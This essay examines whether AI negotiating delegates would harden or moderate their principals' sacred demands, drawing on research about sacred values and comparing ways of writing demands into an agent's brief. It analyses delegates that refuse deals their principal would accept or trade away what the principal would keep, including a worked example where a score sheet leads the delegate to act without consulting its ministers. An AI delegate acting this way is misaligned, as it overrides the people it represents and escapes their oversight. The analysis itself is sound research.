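# Whether AI delegates would harden or moderate their principals' non-negotiable demands

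## What would it mean for a delegate to harden or moderate a demand?

People and governments often negotiate through a delegate, such as a diplomat, a lawyer or an estate agent. The principal is the person, group or state with the stake in the dispute. Language models can now conduct a negotiation from the opening offer to the final terms, so a delegate may also be an AI. In some disputes, the principal makes a demand for something it considers beyond price, such as a holy site or a homeland. People who make such demands sometimes turn down large sums but soften when the other side apologises or recognises their claim. An AI delegate might hold to the demand after its principal would have settled, or give it up when the principal never would. It might also find terms that the principal welcomes but had not managed to reach.

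Suppose a hilltop shrine stands on the border between two states, North and South. Both peoples believe that a saint left her footprint in the rock there. Southern police control the gate, northern pilgrims may enter on four days a year, and last spring a brawl between the two congregations left an altar broken. Each government gives an AI delegate a written brief, and the two delegates must negotiate who keeps the keys, who worships when, who pays for repairs, who gets the income from the pilgrims' car park, and what each government will say about the altar.

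The footprint makes this harder than a dispute over a car park alone. *What Is Sacred Space?* (Hassner, 2021) follows the religion scholar Mircea Eliade in giving sacred places three functions: believers communicate with the divine there, expect blessings or healing from a divine presence, and see in the layout a picture of the order of the world. Hassner calls how well a site serves these functions its centrality. Reports of a past revelation raise it most, particularly where a physical trace survives. Unlike a village chapel, the rock has no substitute, and two religions that revere it will each want their own rites and rules there.

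A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. An agent is a model that can also act over many steps, for instance by reading documents and sending offers. Its principal instructs it in ordinary language, usually in a brief that it reads before the talks begin, and can add messages later. "Never give up the keys" would be a red line, an instruction that forbids the delegate from accepting certain terms whatever the other side offers.

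### No-deal values and the range of possible deals

Each government has a fallback if the talks fail. South keeps the gate and puts up with the brawls, while North can wait, go to court or send troops. A party's no-deal value (economists say "reservation value") is what it gets, or believes it gets, from its fallback, and it should reject any deal worth less to it than that.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) considers two parties who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. It is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, let the whole stake be 1, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be what a fight costs A and B. If neither side minds risk, both prefer any settlement that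 gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width *a* + *b*, so it exists because fighting is costly.

Mistaken beliefs can keep the parties from seeing the bargaining range. If both parties in the $100 case feel certain of victory, each values a fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. An AI delegate that misjudges what will happen if talks fail could therefore refuse a good offer or accept a bad one, even when neither side holds anything sacred.

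### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as "possessing infinite or transcendental significance that precludes comparisons, trade-offs" and any other mingling with ordinary values. Other researchers use the term "protected value". Sacred values need not be religious. Racial equality is sacred to many social democrats, for example, and individual autonomy to radical libertarians.

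A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when the shrine delegates trade a share of the repair bill for a share of the car-park income. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, as when North offers two billion dollars for the keys. In a tragic trade-off both goods are sacred, as when South must choose between keeping the gate shut and saving pilgrims' lives. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) gives more everyday examples. A village president who must choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square faces a taboo trade-off, and a manager who can either improve poor working conditions or deal with severe pollution faces a tragic one. Participants found taboo choices easier than routine ones, and tragic choices by far the hardest.

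Tetlock and colleagues argue that some commitments consist partly in a refusal to compare, so that a parent who names a price for a child has betrayed the role even if nobody pays. Difficulty of comparison does not explain this taboo, since shoppers compare apples with oranges without shame. Their model predicts that onlookers grow angrier the longer someone contemplates such an exchange, even if that person eventually refuses. A delegate that spends forty messages exploring what the keys might fetch may therefore harm its principal even if it then declines.

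A delegate also cannot tell from the subject of a dispute which exchanges are taboo. Tetlock and colleagues expected free-market libertarians to tolerate a trade in votes or body organs, and Marxists to object even to many everyday market dealings. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) also reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

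### High prices, bluffs and things nobody can cut in two

An owner who refuses low offers may hold a sacred value or may just want a very high price. Higher offers reveal the difference, because an owner who wants a high price sells once the bid reaches it. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) gives the example of the Lakota Sioux, an impoverished people who have angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills, which the US government has claimed since 1877. They say that their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. Adding money to a deal over a sacred value can even increase opposition, which researchers call the backfire effect. A symbolic concession, such as an apology or recognition of a claim, can reduce opposition. Such a concession has little or no material worth but requires the giver to compromise on its own values.

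Some policy makers reply that all such values are only "pseudo-sacred". Time, energy and money are scarce, so nobody can devote everything to one value, and a person who refuses a fortune may be holding out for something better, such as glory. Atran and Axelrod answer that a theory which can relabel any refusal as a hidden benefit explains and predicts nothing. This answers the relabelling argument but does not prove that every offer would fail. Tetlock and colleagues themselves caution that a community's declared policy is an expressed preference, which people's actual choices may contradict. A delegate can use a narrower test of whether a better material offer makes its principal more willing to accept a deal, less willing, or neither.

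A bluff is a false statement about what one would accept. Negotiators have a motive to bluff because the side that seems readier to walk away can often get better terms, and Atran and Axelrod grant that politicians sometimes exploit sacred values for votes or prestige. If North's delegate learned its government's position from speeches, it would treat every exaggeration as sincere. The anthropologist Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, gives Gaza as an example of how a government's actions can differ from its statements. By his account, successive Israeli governments from 1972 proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but in 2005 Israel dismantled its settlements there and moved the settlers out.

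Physical indivisibility is a different property. An owner may be glad to sell a painting that can't usefully be cut in half, while a forest that is easy to divide may be sacred throughout. Sosis distinguishes temples and cemeteries, which have clear edges and which believers generally treat as indivisible, from sacred land, which is vaguer. The idea of the land must stay whole, but that idea may bear little resemblance to the ground in dispute, which leaves more room to negotiate over the ground. On that view, North and South would find it easier to redraw the border around the shrine's hill than to share the rock on top of it.

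### Indivisible issues and the causes of war

Political scientists study such demands to help explain why wars happen. Fighting is costly, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon considers why they might still fail. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. The issue may also be impossible to divide. If it allows only two outcomes, neither may be one that both governments prefer to war.

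Fearon finds this last explanation logically sound but rarely convincing. Most disputes have many dimensions, and governments can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Where an issue has only two possible resolutions, the parties could alternate or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. Fearon concedes that these arrangements often fail in practice. For example, a dispute over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and having two kings take turns would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He concludes that issues usually become indivisible because of domestic politics and similar forces, not because of their own nature.

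Fearon's first remedy, the side payment, is a taboo trade-off when the dispute is over something sacred, such as a shrine. An offer of money that would settle a border dispute may then push the two sides further apart.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further than Fearon and denies that indivisibility explains war even in principle. Suppose that the shrine must go entirely to one side, that North would win a war with probability *p*, and that fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the shrine's value. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to North and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to South, while a lottery with the same odds is worth *p* and 1 − *p*. If the odds are even and fighting would destroy a fifth of the value, each side can expect 0.5 from the lottery and 0.4 from war. Some agreement is therefore always better for both sides than fighting, whatever the object. But the loser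 of the lottery still has an army and a reason to use it. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

The calculation assumes that each side cares only about who ends up with the shrine and what the fighting destroys, not about how the shrine changes hands. A congregation that considers it desecration to stake the shrine on a coin toss does not value the lottery at *p*. One can subtract the desecration from the lottery's value, but the lottery may then be no better than war. Sacred values are an obstacle in addition to commitment, which remains a serious problem for North and South. Their AI delegates could agree on a lottery in seconds, but the two governments would still be free to ignore it.

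In a passage that appears in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), the political scientist Stacie Goddard calls indivisible territory "a social construct" and a contingent outcome. According to Powell's summary of her argument, whether land appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. A justification that wins supporters at home can leave a government unable to admit that the other side's claim has any merit. Hassner (2006) argues in *The Path to Intractability* that as a territorial dispute ages, the parties come to see the territory as a more cohesive whole with clearer boundaries, and find it harder to think of anything that could replace it.

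A demand that arose from argument or habit is not necessarily easy to undo. Sosis cites the political scientist Monica Toft, who sees no good reason to expect indivisibility created by people to be easier to overcome than natural indivisibility. But in *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) analyses successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. On Goddard's account, an AI delegate's choice of words matters, because arguing North's case from exclusive divine title may help to make the shrine indivisible, even if North's government began with a looser claim. On Hassner's account, delay entrenches disputes, so a delegate that turns down a workable offer this year may leave its principal with a harder dispute in ten years.

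### The informed principal and four outcomes

A delegate should be judged by what its principal would accept if the principal kept its own values and knew the full terms, the likely consequences of no deal and the other available offers. Peace alone is a poor standard because it would count every surrender as a success. Following the brief to the letter is no better a standard, since the principal writes the brief without knowing what offers will come later.

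This standard is hard to apply. People who are outraged by a deal may go along with it when it is described differently, so a principal that has heard only a flattering description is not informed. It should also hear the description its angriest citizen would give. Many principals are groups, and their members may disagree. South's cabinet may endorse a deal that South's congregation would reject, so somebody has to decide beforehand whose acceptance counts.

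Applied to South's delegate, the standard yields four outcomes.

| Outcome | Delegate and informed principal | At the shrine |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful holding | The delegate refuses, and the principal would have refused too | The delegate turns down two billion dollars for the keys, as the government would have done |
| Hardening | The delegate refuses a settlement that the principal would have accepted | North offers an apology and asks for six more days of worship; the delegate treats any new day as a threat to the keys and breaks off the talks |
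| Trading away | The delegate accepts a settlement that the principal would have rejected | The delegate gives up the keys for cheap access to a northern port |
| Moderation | The delegate reaches a settlement that the principal endorses but would not have reached alone | Both governments apologise for the altar, and a family that both congregations trust opens the gate each morning |

Under the last clause in the definition of moderation, the machine has not moderated South's demand if South's diplomats would have signed the same terms by themselves, though it has saved them time.

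The rate of agreement between AI delegates is easy to measure, but it does not distinguish trading away a demand from moderating it. Suppose that two delegates each settle 80 out of 100 disputes like this one, and that principals who study the full terms endorse 75 of the first delegate's settlements and 20 of the second's. The agreement rate is 80 per cent for both, although the second delegate gave away something its principal would have kept in 60 cases. A low rate could likewise reflect either faithful holding or hardening. Scoring settlements by points does not help if the scorer gives the keys a value that enough port access can outweigh, because the scorer has then already assumed that the keys can be traded.

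Telling the outcomes apart requires evidence from the principal. Someone has to show the principal the terms the delegate accepted, or the best offer the delegate turned down, and ask whether the principal would have signed. Showing that the delegate moderated a demand also requires comparing the result with what the same principal achieves when it negotiates for itself.

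## How do people react when asked to trade a sacred value?

Researchers have shown draft peace deals to people living with a conflict and asked how they would react. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. A two-state settlement would force many of the settlers out of their homes. The refugees claim a right to return to lands and homes Palestinians lost in what is now Israel. Half the students identified with Hamas, an Islamist movement, or with its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

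All the respondents opposed the proposed compromises, but some would refuse them however great the benefit to their people. Ginges and colleagues classed this group as moral absolutists. By that test, 46 per cent of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred, 54 per cent of the students held both Jerusalem and the right of return sacred, and about 80 per cent of the refugees held the right of return sacred. The others strongly preferred not to compromise but did not rule it out in extreme circumstances.

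The researchers then split each sample at random into thirds. One third read a compromise with nothing added, another read the same compromise plus a material benefit, and the last read the compromise plus a symbolic concession by the other side. Each population considered two deals, which are shortened here.

| Respondents | Bare compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
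| Students | Two states; Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally renounces the sacred right it believes it has to the West Bank |
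| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Two states; Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but absorbs no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
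| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces the sacred right it believes it has to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |

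Ginges and colleagues designed the symbolic concessions to add no material benefit. In the first settler deal, for instance, Israel gains nothing practical when Palestinians give up their claim to return, because the bare compromise already spares it from absorbing refugees.

### The backfire effect

Respondents reported their anger and disgust at the deal and predicted how far their own community would support violence against it. Refugees also answered a question about feeling joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among people with only a strong preference, those who read the deal with the added benefit were less angry and less inclined towards violence than those who read the compromise alone, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, those who read the deal with the added benefit were angrier and more supportive of violence.

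This contrast between the two groups appeared in all four experiments with students and settlers, with P values of at most 0.0065. (A P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) The tests were one-tailed, which means they tested only for a difference in the predicted direction. This makes significance easier to reach. The absolutist refugees showed the same pattern as the other absolutists.

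Dislike of the payer cannot fully explain why the deals offended people. Israel was to pay the Palestinian students, but the settlers' money would have come from the United States, an ally. People were also offended by the two of the six deals that offered peace and security instead of cash.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. An Israeli concession multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by 0.518, and the odds of reporting joy at a suicide attack among refugees by 0.519. A Palestinian concession multiplied the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by 0.25. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 40 per cent of the students had been intensely angry at the bare compromise, a factor of 0.518 would lower that to about 26 per cent.

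The concessions did not seem to make respondents more confident that the deal would succeed, so an apology may calm people for some reason other than suggesting that the other side will keep its word. In interviews that Ginges and colleagues quote, a Hamas spokesman and a former Israeli general each asked for words of this kind before they would bargain.

Ginges and colleagues report anger and support for violence, but a delegate cannot infer from either measure whether its principal would sign, because a calmer respondent may still reject the deal. They also compared offers that included money with offers that did not, without raising the sum step by step, so the experiments do not show that every larger offer would have provoked a worse reaction.

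### Iran's nuclear programme and other follow-ups

A demand can become sacred much faster than over the centuries of history behind holy land. Iran's government has called its nuclear programme an inalienable right and compared the dispute to the mid-20th-century struggle to nationalise Iranian oil. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) asked 75 Iranians about a deal to end the programme, either with or without $40 billion from the European Union. Those who held the programme sacred expected Iranians to be angrier about the deal if it included the money. However, only eight respondents held it sacred, and the survey did not separate nuclear energy from nuclear weapons.

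Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, recruited 1,997 Iranians online and asked 1,418 of them about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. In the basic version of the deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. In the energy experiment, 14 per cent of respondents said Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits.

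Reactions to the money and to the sanctions did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, the additions lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The evidence for anger is stronger (P = 0.013), since the result for approval (P = 0.041) relies on a one-tailed test. Because of the pooling, neither result shows that money alone or sanctions alone would backfire. Suspicion that the deal was a trick did not explain the effect. The remaining respondents reacted much the same to every version, including the one that offered $40 billion.

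In the weapons experiment, 13 per cent of participants held the programme sacred, and adding money or a threat made no significant difference to their reactions. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the backfire was specific to nuclear energy, but their data support this only weakly. The difference between the two experiments was not significant for anger (P = 0.067) or approval (P = 0.55), and only 75 people held the weapons programme sacred, compared with 193 for energy. Still, someone who says "no matter how great the benefits" will not necessarily get angrier at a better offer.

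The version of the Iranian deal without money also included a matching sacrifice by Israel, so a delegate should not assume that it can safely add money once the other side has given something up too.

*Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) cites further backfire results from disputes over Islamic law in Indonesia and the Babri Mosque in India. At least one of Atran, Ginges and Medin took part in all of these studies, from the West Bank to India, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than the same results from unconnected teams would be.

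### Anger at the person who considers the offer

A delegate has to think about an offer before it can refuse it. Tetlock and colleagues tested how onlookers judge people for thinking about such trades. They told 228 participants about a hospital director who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Depending on the version, the director either found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and thought for a long time.

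Participants' outrage depended mostly on what Robert chose, but also on how long he took. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny quickly and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought. He did the right thing both times, so the extra outrage was for having found the choice hard. Tetlock and colleagues use the term "mere-contemplation effect" for the taint a person acquires by considering a forbidden exchange, even if they do so briefly and then reject it. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when Robert deliberated for a long time and then chose the equipment and salaries.

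Other participants read a tragic version in which two boys needed the only available liver. Their average outrage was lower when the decision-maker thought for a long time, falling from 4.37 to 3.18. Slow deliberation seemed respectful when the choice was between two lives, but seemed like haggling when one of the options was money.

The participants were judging a human, so the result may not apply to an AI delegate whose principal reads a record of its reasoning.

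People may also try to make up for having thought about such an exchange. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, or reaffirming a value after contact with a violation of it. In another experiment, they asked students recruited from political groups to judge routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Outrage averaged 4.48 for taboo purchases and 2.68 for routine ones, although libertarians barely objected to either.

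The students also rated how willing they would be to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights, some before judging the list of purchases and others afterwards. Among mainstream liberals and conservatives, average willingness was about 4.4 out of 7 for those who answered before and about 5.6 for those who answered after. It hardly differed among libertarians, who liked the proposal, or among Marxists, who were already strongly against it.

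These students only stated an intention, and nobody checked whether they turned up. Tetlock and colleagues also offer a less dramatic explanation: the list may have made the threat of such markets seem more real. Under either explanation, a delegate that passes every taboo offer to its principal for a decision could make the principal more committed to its demand.

Similar reactions occur outside politics. *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012) found moral distress and a consumer backlash when religious and health organisations used openly commercial methods such as rebranding.

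### How easily stated values give way

Much of this research relies on people's own statements that no benefit could justify trading a sacred value. Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how well such statements hold up under questioning in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students, including cutting down an old-growth forest, buying clothes made by child workers and electing a politician who had made racist comments. The students called 57 per cent of these unacceptable whatever the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each one.

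People could describe an exception to about half of their protected values, but they withdrew only about 10 per cent of them. Many evidently kept a rule even after describing an exception to it. In a later experiment, written challenges lowered the share of challenged items that people treated as protected values from 48 to 34 per cent, while the share among unchallenged items stayed almost the same. In a different version, the overall share fell from 57 to 54 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

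In the second of these experiments, most of the exceptions people thought of were exchanges of like for like, such as some lives for more lives or one species for several. These are closer to tragic trade-offs than to sales. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being the US president and choosing between cuts to two programmes they wanted to protect. In about two-thirds of cases, participants saw nothing immoral in sacrificing one programme for the other.

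People were even more willing to compromise on these values when the risk of harm was small. Participants acted as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some of the people who ate it or drive wild species to extinction. Some said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would not accept it even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, these participants approved it in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 7.5 per cent when the chance of harm was one in ten. Someone who put a value above everything else would reject the small risk too.

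Baron and Leshner found that most protected values survived a direct challenge, and that they softened most clearly when the possible violation was small or unlikely. A government, for example, might accept a slight risk of damage to a shrine during repairs and still refuse to sell control of it at any price. Baron and Leshner suggest that this kind of probing might help in negotiations, but their conclusion that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held" is stronger than their results support.

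The participants also had little at stake, since most were students or internet users answering questions about dolphins, forests and distant factories. Ginges and colleagues ran their experiments partly to answer the charge that such values are only "pseudo-sacred", and chose people for whom the dispute was central to their lives. But Baron and Leshner let people find their own reasons for making an exception, whereas Ginges and colleagues presented a finished deal whose terms someone else had set. The two sets of results are compatible if people will revise a principle on their own but resent being offered something to give it up.

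### Principles and the cost of having no deal

Parties may also hold to a sacred value only when they would lose little by doing so. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) paired 212 business students for a role-play between a logging company and a Dakota tribe. The company had bought the right to harvest four groves on land the tribe held sacred. The pairs negotiated how many groves the company would cut, by what method, and how many educational facilities it would sponsor for the tribe.

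Before the talks, half of the pairs wrote passionately about the principles at stake, and the others wrote about how they would approach the negotiation. The researchers also varied how well each side expected to do without a deal. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court. Negotiators in the strong condition believed they had a 25 per cent chance of losing there, and those in the weak condition believed they had a 75 per cent chance. Both members of a pair were in the same condition.

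When negotiators had strong alternatives to a deal, 21 per cent of the pairs who had focused on principles failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Those who had focused on principles also liked and trusted their opponents less. When the alternatives were weak, all of the pairs who had focused on principles reached a deal and 8 per cent of the others did not, but this difference was not significant. Tenbrunsel and colleagues infer that some issues are pseudo-sacred, meaning that negotiators treat them as sacred until refusing a deal would leave them much worse off.

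There were only about 25 pairs in each condition, so 21 per cent is roughly five failed negotiations and 4 per cent is one. The exercise also gave the sacred land a point value before the negotiations began. The tribe's scoring sheet deducted 800 points for each clear-cut grove, and two educational facilities made up that loss. A student who followed the sheet would treat the groves as ordinary goods, regardless of what the Dakota in the story believed.

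Even a negotiator who cared only about the trees might have behaved this way. With a 75 per cent chance of losing in court, the tribe could expect to lose three of the four groves on average, so giving up one to keep the other three would protect more sacred land than refusing. Tenbrunsel and colleagues recognise that failing to reach a deal may threaten a sacred value more than a concession does. Their result therefore cannot show whether negotiators held the value loosely or held it firmly and conceded to protect it.

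A delegate needs to know which of these it faces. Suppose South's delegate learns that the army is about to lose the hilltop. A shared-custody deal may now serve its government's value if the government wants above all to keep the rock in southern hands. But if the government considers signing any such deal a betrayal, the worse military outlook gives it no reason to accept.

### What a delegate would need to know

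Almost all of these findings come from hypothetical deals and role-plays, in which people face no consequences for outrage or refusal, but some evidence links stated values to real choices. Sheikh and colleagues describe a 2012 study by the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and colleagues, who asked people to choose between opposing statements and then asked whether any sum of money would make them switch sides. Those who said no sum would were much less willing to auction off their position for real money. Such refusals are therefore some evidence of sincerity, although selling a statement for cash is very different from giving up a homeland.

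Such refusals are also very common. When Sheikh and colleagues gave half of the same list to 334 people, the average respondent refused to sell 22 of 31 positions. The full list ranged from belief in God to a preference for Mac or PC computers. A delegate that treated every such refusal as non-negotiable would have little left to trade.

The order of questions can also affect how many values people call sacred. In a small experiment in New York, people who were first asked about their religious practice claimed an average of 15.85 sacred values, compared with 13.50 among those asked afterwards. Sheikh and colleagues found that young Palestinians who took part in religious ritual more often tended to hold more sacred values, particularly if they saw their group as under threat. An AI delegate that interviews its principal during a crisis, or after asking about faith, may therefore record a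 firmer demand than it otherwise would.

None of this detects a deliberate bluff. Tenbrunsel and colleagues suggest that people may claim a value is sacred as a tactic, but did not test this, and Baron and Leshner note that negotiators almost expect each other to exaggerate at the start. A delegate has an easier task with its own principal, which has less reason than an opponent to mislead it. It can ask in private what the principal fears losing, and whether a small risk, a temporary arrangement or a sacrifice for the sake of the same value would be acceptable. The answers reveal more than a single "never" does. Asking the other side these questions would be riskier, since it might take them as an opening bid.

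The delegate must also learn which offers would be insulting. The Program on Negotiation's *Is the Issue Really Sacred?* describes a dinner guest who had no time to buy wine and hands the host a $20 bill instead. The host could buy the same bottle with the money, yet most people would find the gesture highly inappropriate. An offer's cash value is therefore a poor guide to whether it will insult someone.

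People also react to the emotion a negotiator shows. In ordinary bargaining, showing sadness can look like weakness and invite exploitation, but *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* reports the opposite when the issue is sacred. Training a delegate to hide any sign of regret could therefore make it less effective in these negotiations.

When the principal is a group, its average reaction can mislead. In the Iranian energy survey, one respondent in seven held the programme sacred, and the rest were indifferent to the added money or threat. A delegate that looked only at the national average could miss the backfire among this minority, who were more religious and more nationalistic than the others, and closer to the government that would have to sign any deal.

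## How can a non-negotiable demand be written into an agent's instructions?

South's government has to turn its demand into a brief before the talks begin. North may offer any combination of shared keys, money and words about the altar, so the delegate needs a way to decide which combinations to accept. The brief could score each term with points, list terms the delegate must never accept, or make the value of one term depend on the others in the offer. The delegate can end up accepting an offer under one of these methods and rejecting the same offer under another.

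Suppose North proposes that the two states share control of the shrine. If South's ministers saw the full terms, they would rate shared control at 40 points. They would add 25 if North acknowledged South's claim to the shrine, and subtract 20 if North offered money, because the deal would then look like a sale. They rate no deal at 55, since South would keep the gate but the brawls would continue. So they would sign a deal for shared control with an acknowledgement (65) and reject one for shared control with money (20). The delegate can see only its brief, not these ratings.

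### A weighted score sheet

Researchers who build test negotiations for AI agents commonly give each agent a score sheet. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. There are five issues with three to five options each, and a deal picks one option per issue, which allows 720 deals. Each party has a private score for every option, and its score for a deal *x* is the sum

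*S*(*x*) = *s*₁(*x*₁) + *s*₂(*x*₂) + … + *s*₅(*x*₅).

The party should accept a deal only if this sum reaches its threshold, which is usually also the value it gets if there is no deal. The prompt gives the agent its scores and threshold. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum and threshold for repeated negotiations among five parties. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran 180,098 negotiations between AI agents and also used points to score those that covered several issues.

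Suppose South's civil servants write such a sheet. They give full control 60 points, shared control 30, and money up to 50, depending on the sum. An acknowledgement gets 0 because it brings in neither land nor income. Ending the talks without a deal gets 55. The table compares an agent that follows this sheet, an agent whose red line is full control, and the ministers' own judgement.

| Deal | Score-sheet agent | Red-line agent | South's ministers |
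|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control alone | 30, refuses | Refuses | 40, would reject |
| Shared control with money | 80, accepts | Refuses | 20, would reject |
| Shared control with an acknowledgement | 30, refuses | Refuses | 65, would accept |
| Shared control with both | 80, accepts | Refuses | 45, would reject |

The score-sheet agent gets three of the four deals wrong. It trades away control in both deals that include money, and it refuses the only deal its principal would sign. It accepts shared control once the money is worth 25 points, and a larger sum only raises the deal's score.

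The last row is based on the assumption that money spoils even a deal that includes an acknowledgement. The Iranian survey on nuclear energy offers some support for this, since adding money or a threat backfired even though the proposed deal included a matching sacrifice by Israel.

Changing the numbers on the sheet would not fix it, because a sum gives money the same number in every deal. South sees money as a gain when it keeps control and a loss when it gives control up. If the civil servants gave shared control 40 points, an acknowledgement 25 and money −20, the sheet would match the ministers on all four deals. But the delegate would then count North's offer to help pay for the altar under full southern control as a loss, even though South would welcome it.

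Adding up scores keeps the brief short. In the airport game, a party needs only 19 scores to rate every deal. If the value of each option could depend in any way on all the others, the principal would have to judge 720 packages.

### Red lines and lexicographic rankings

A red line rules out some deals regardless of their total score. If South demands full control, the delegate accepts *x* only if South keeps full control and *S*(*x*) is at least 55. This delegate won't give up control for money, but it also refuses shared control with an acknowledgement, so it hardens South's demand.

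An agent's brief can combine a red line with an instruction to consult its principal about some offers. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tests agents that bargain for a simulated person over matters such as refunds and deposits. Each agent must never go below a minimum value, may accept on its own at a higher value, and must ask the person before accepting anything in between. Some briefs also forbid the agent to mention a particular sensitive fact. In 30 per cent of situations, the person raises the minimum during the talks.

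An instruction to ask helps only if the scores put the offers in the right order. Suppose South's delegate uses the civil servants' sheet, may accept anything worth 70 points or more, and must ask about anything between 55 and 70. It signs shared control with money, worth 80 points, and turns down shared control with an acknowledgement, worth 30, without asking about either, so the ministers do not hear about the offers in time to intervene.

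South could instead forbid the delegate from accepting money for any loss of control. That would prevent the sale without ruling out every form of sharing. But the delegate would still refuse the deal with the acknowledgement as long as the acknowledgement earned no points on its sheet.

A lexicographic ranking orders deals the way a dictionary orders words. The delegate compares control first and looks at money only if two deals give South equal control. If *c* is the degree of control and *m* is the money, deal *x* beats deal *y* when *c*(*x*) > *c*(*y*), or when *c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*) and *m*(*x*) > *m*(*y*).

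As long as South can keep the gate without a deal, both the lexicographic agent and the red-line agent refuse shared control. But if the army is about to lose the hilltop, shared control would leave South with more control than no deal, so the lexicographic agent accepts it while the red-line agent still refuses. In that case, the red line suits South only if South would consider any shared deal a betrayal.

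Taken literally, a lexicographic ranking also forbids taking any risk with the top-ranked demand, however small, for the sake of a lower-ranked gain. Economists usually assume the Archimedean axiom, under which, for three outcomes *p*, *q* and *r* ranked from best to worst, a gamble between *p* and *r* is better than *q* if the chance of *r* is small enough. If *p* is full control with the car-park income, *q* is full control without the income, and *r* is the loss of the shrine, then South would run some tiny risk of losing the shrine to get the income. As Marginal Revolution's *The Archimedean axiom* (2011) explains, the axiom rules out lexicographic preferences.

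A lexicographic South would refuse the gamble even at odds of one in a billion. Baron and Leshner's participants were less strict, and often accepted a tiny risk to something they had said must not be harmed. A strictly lexicographic delegate might also ignore the car park, because almost any clause slightly changes the chance of keeping control, and the delegate would decide every comparison on that change alone.

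### Bargaining theory without trade-offs

Standard bargaining theory assumes that a large enough gain on one issue can make up for a loss on another. Its best-known solution, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal that maximises

(*u*ₛ(*x*) − *d*ₛ) × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ),

where *u*ₛ and *u*ₙ are the utilities of the deal to South and North, and *d*ₛ and *d*ₙ are their no-deal values. The formula needs a number for every deal, and it uses the gaps between the numbers as well as their order.

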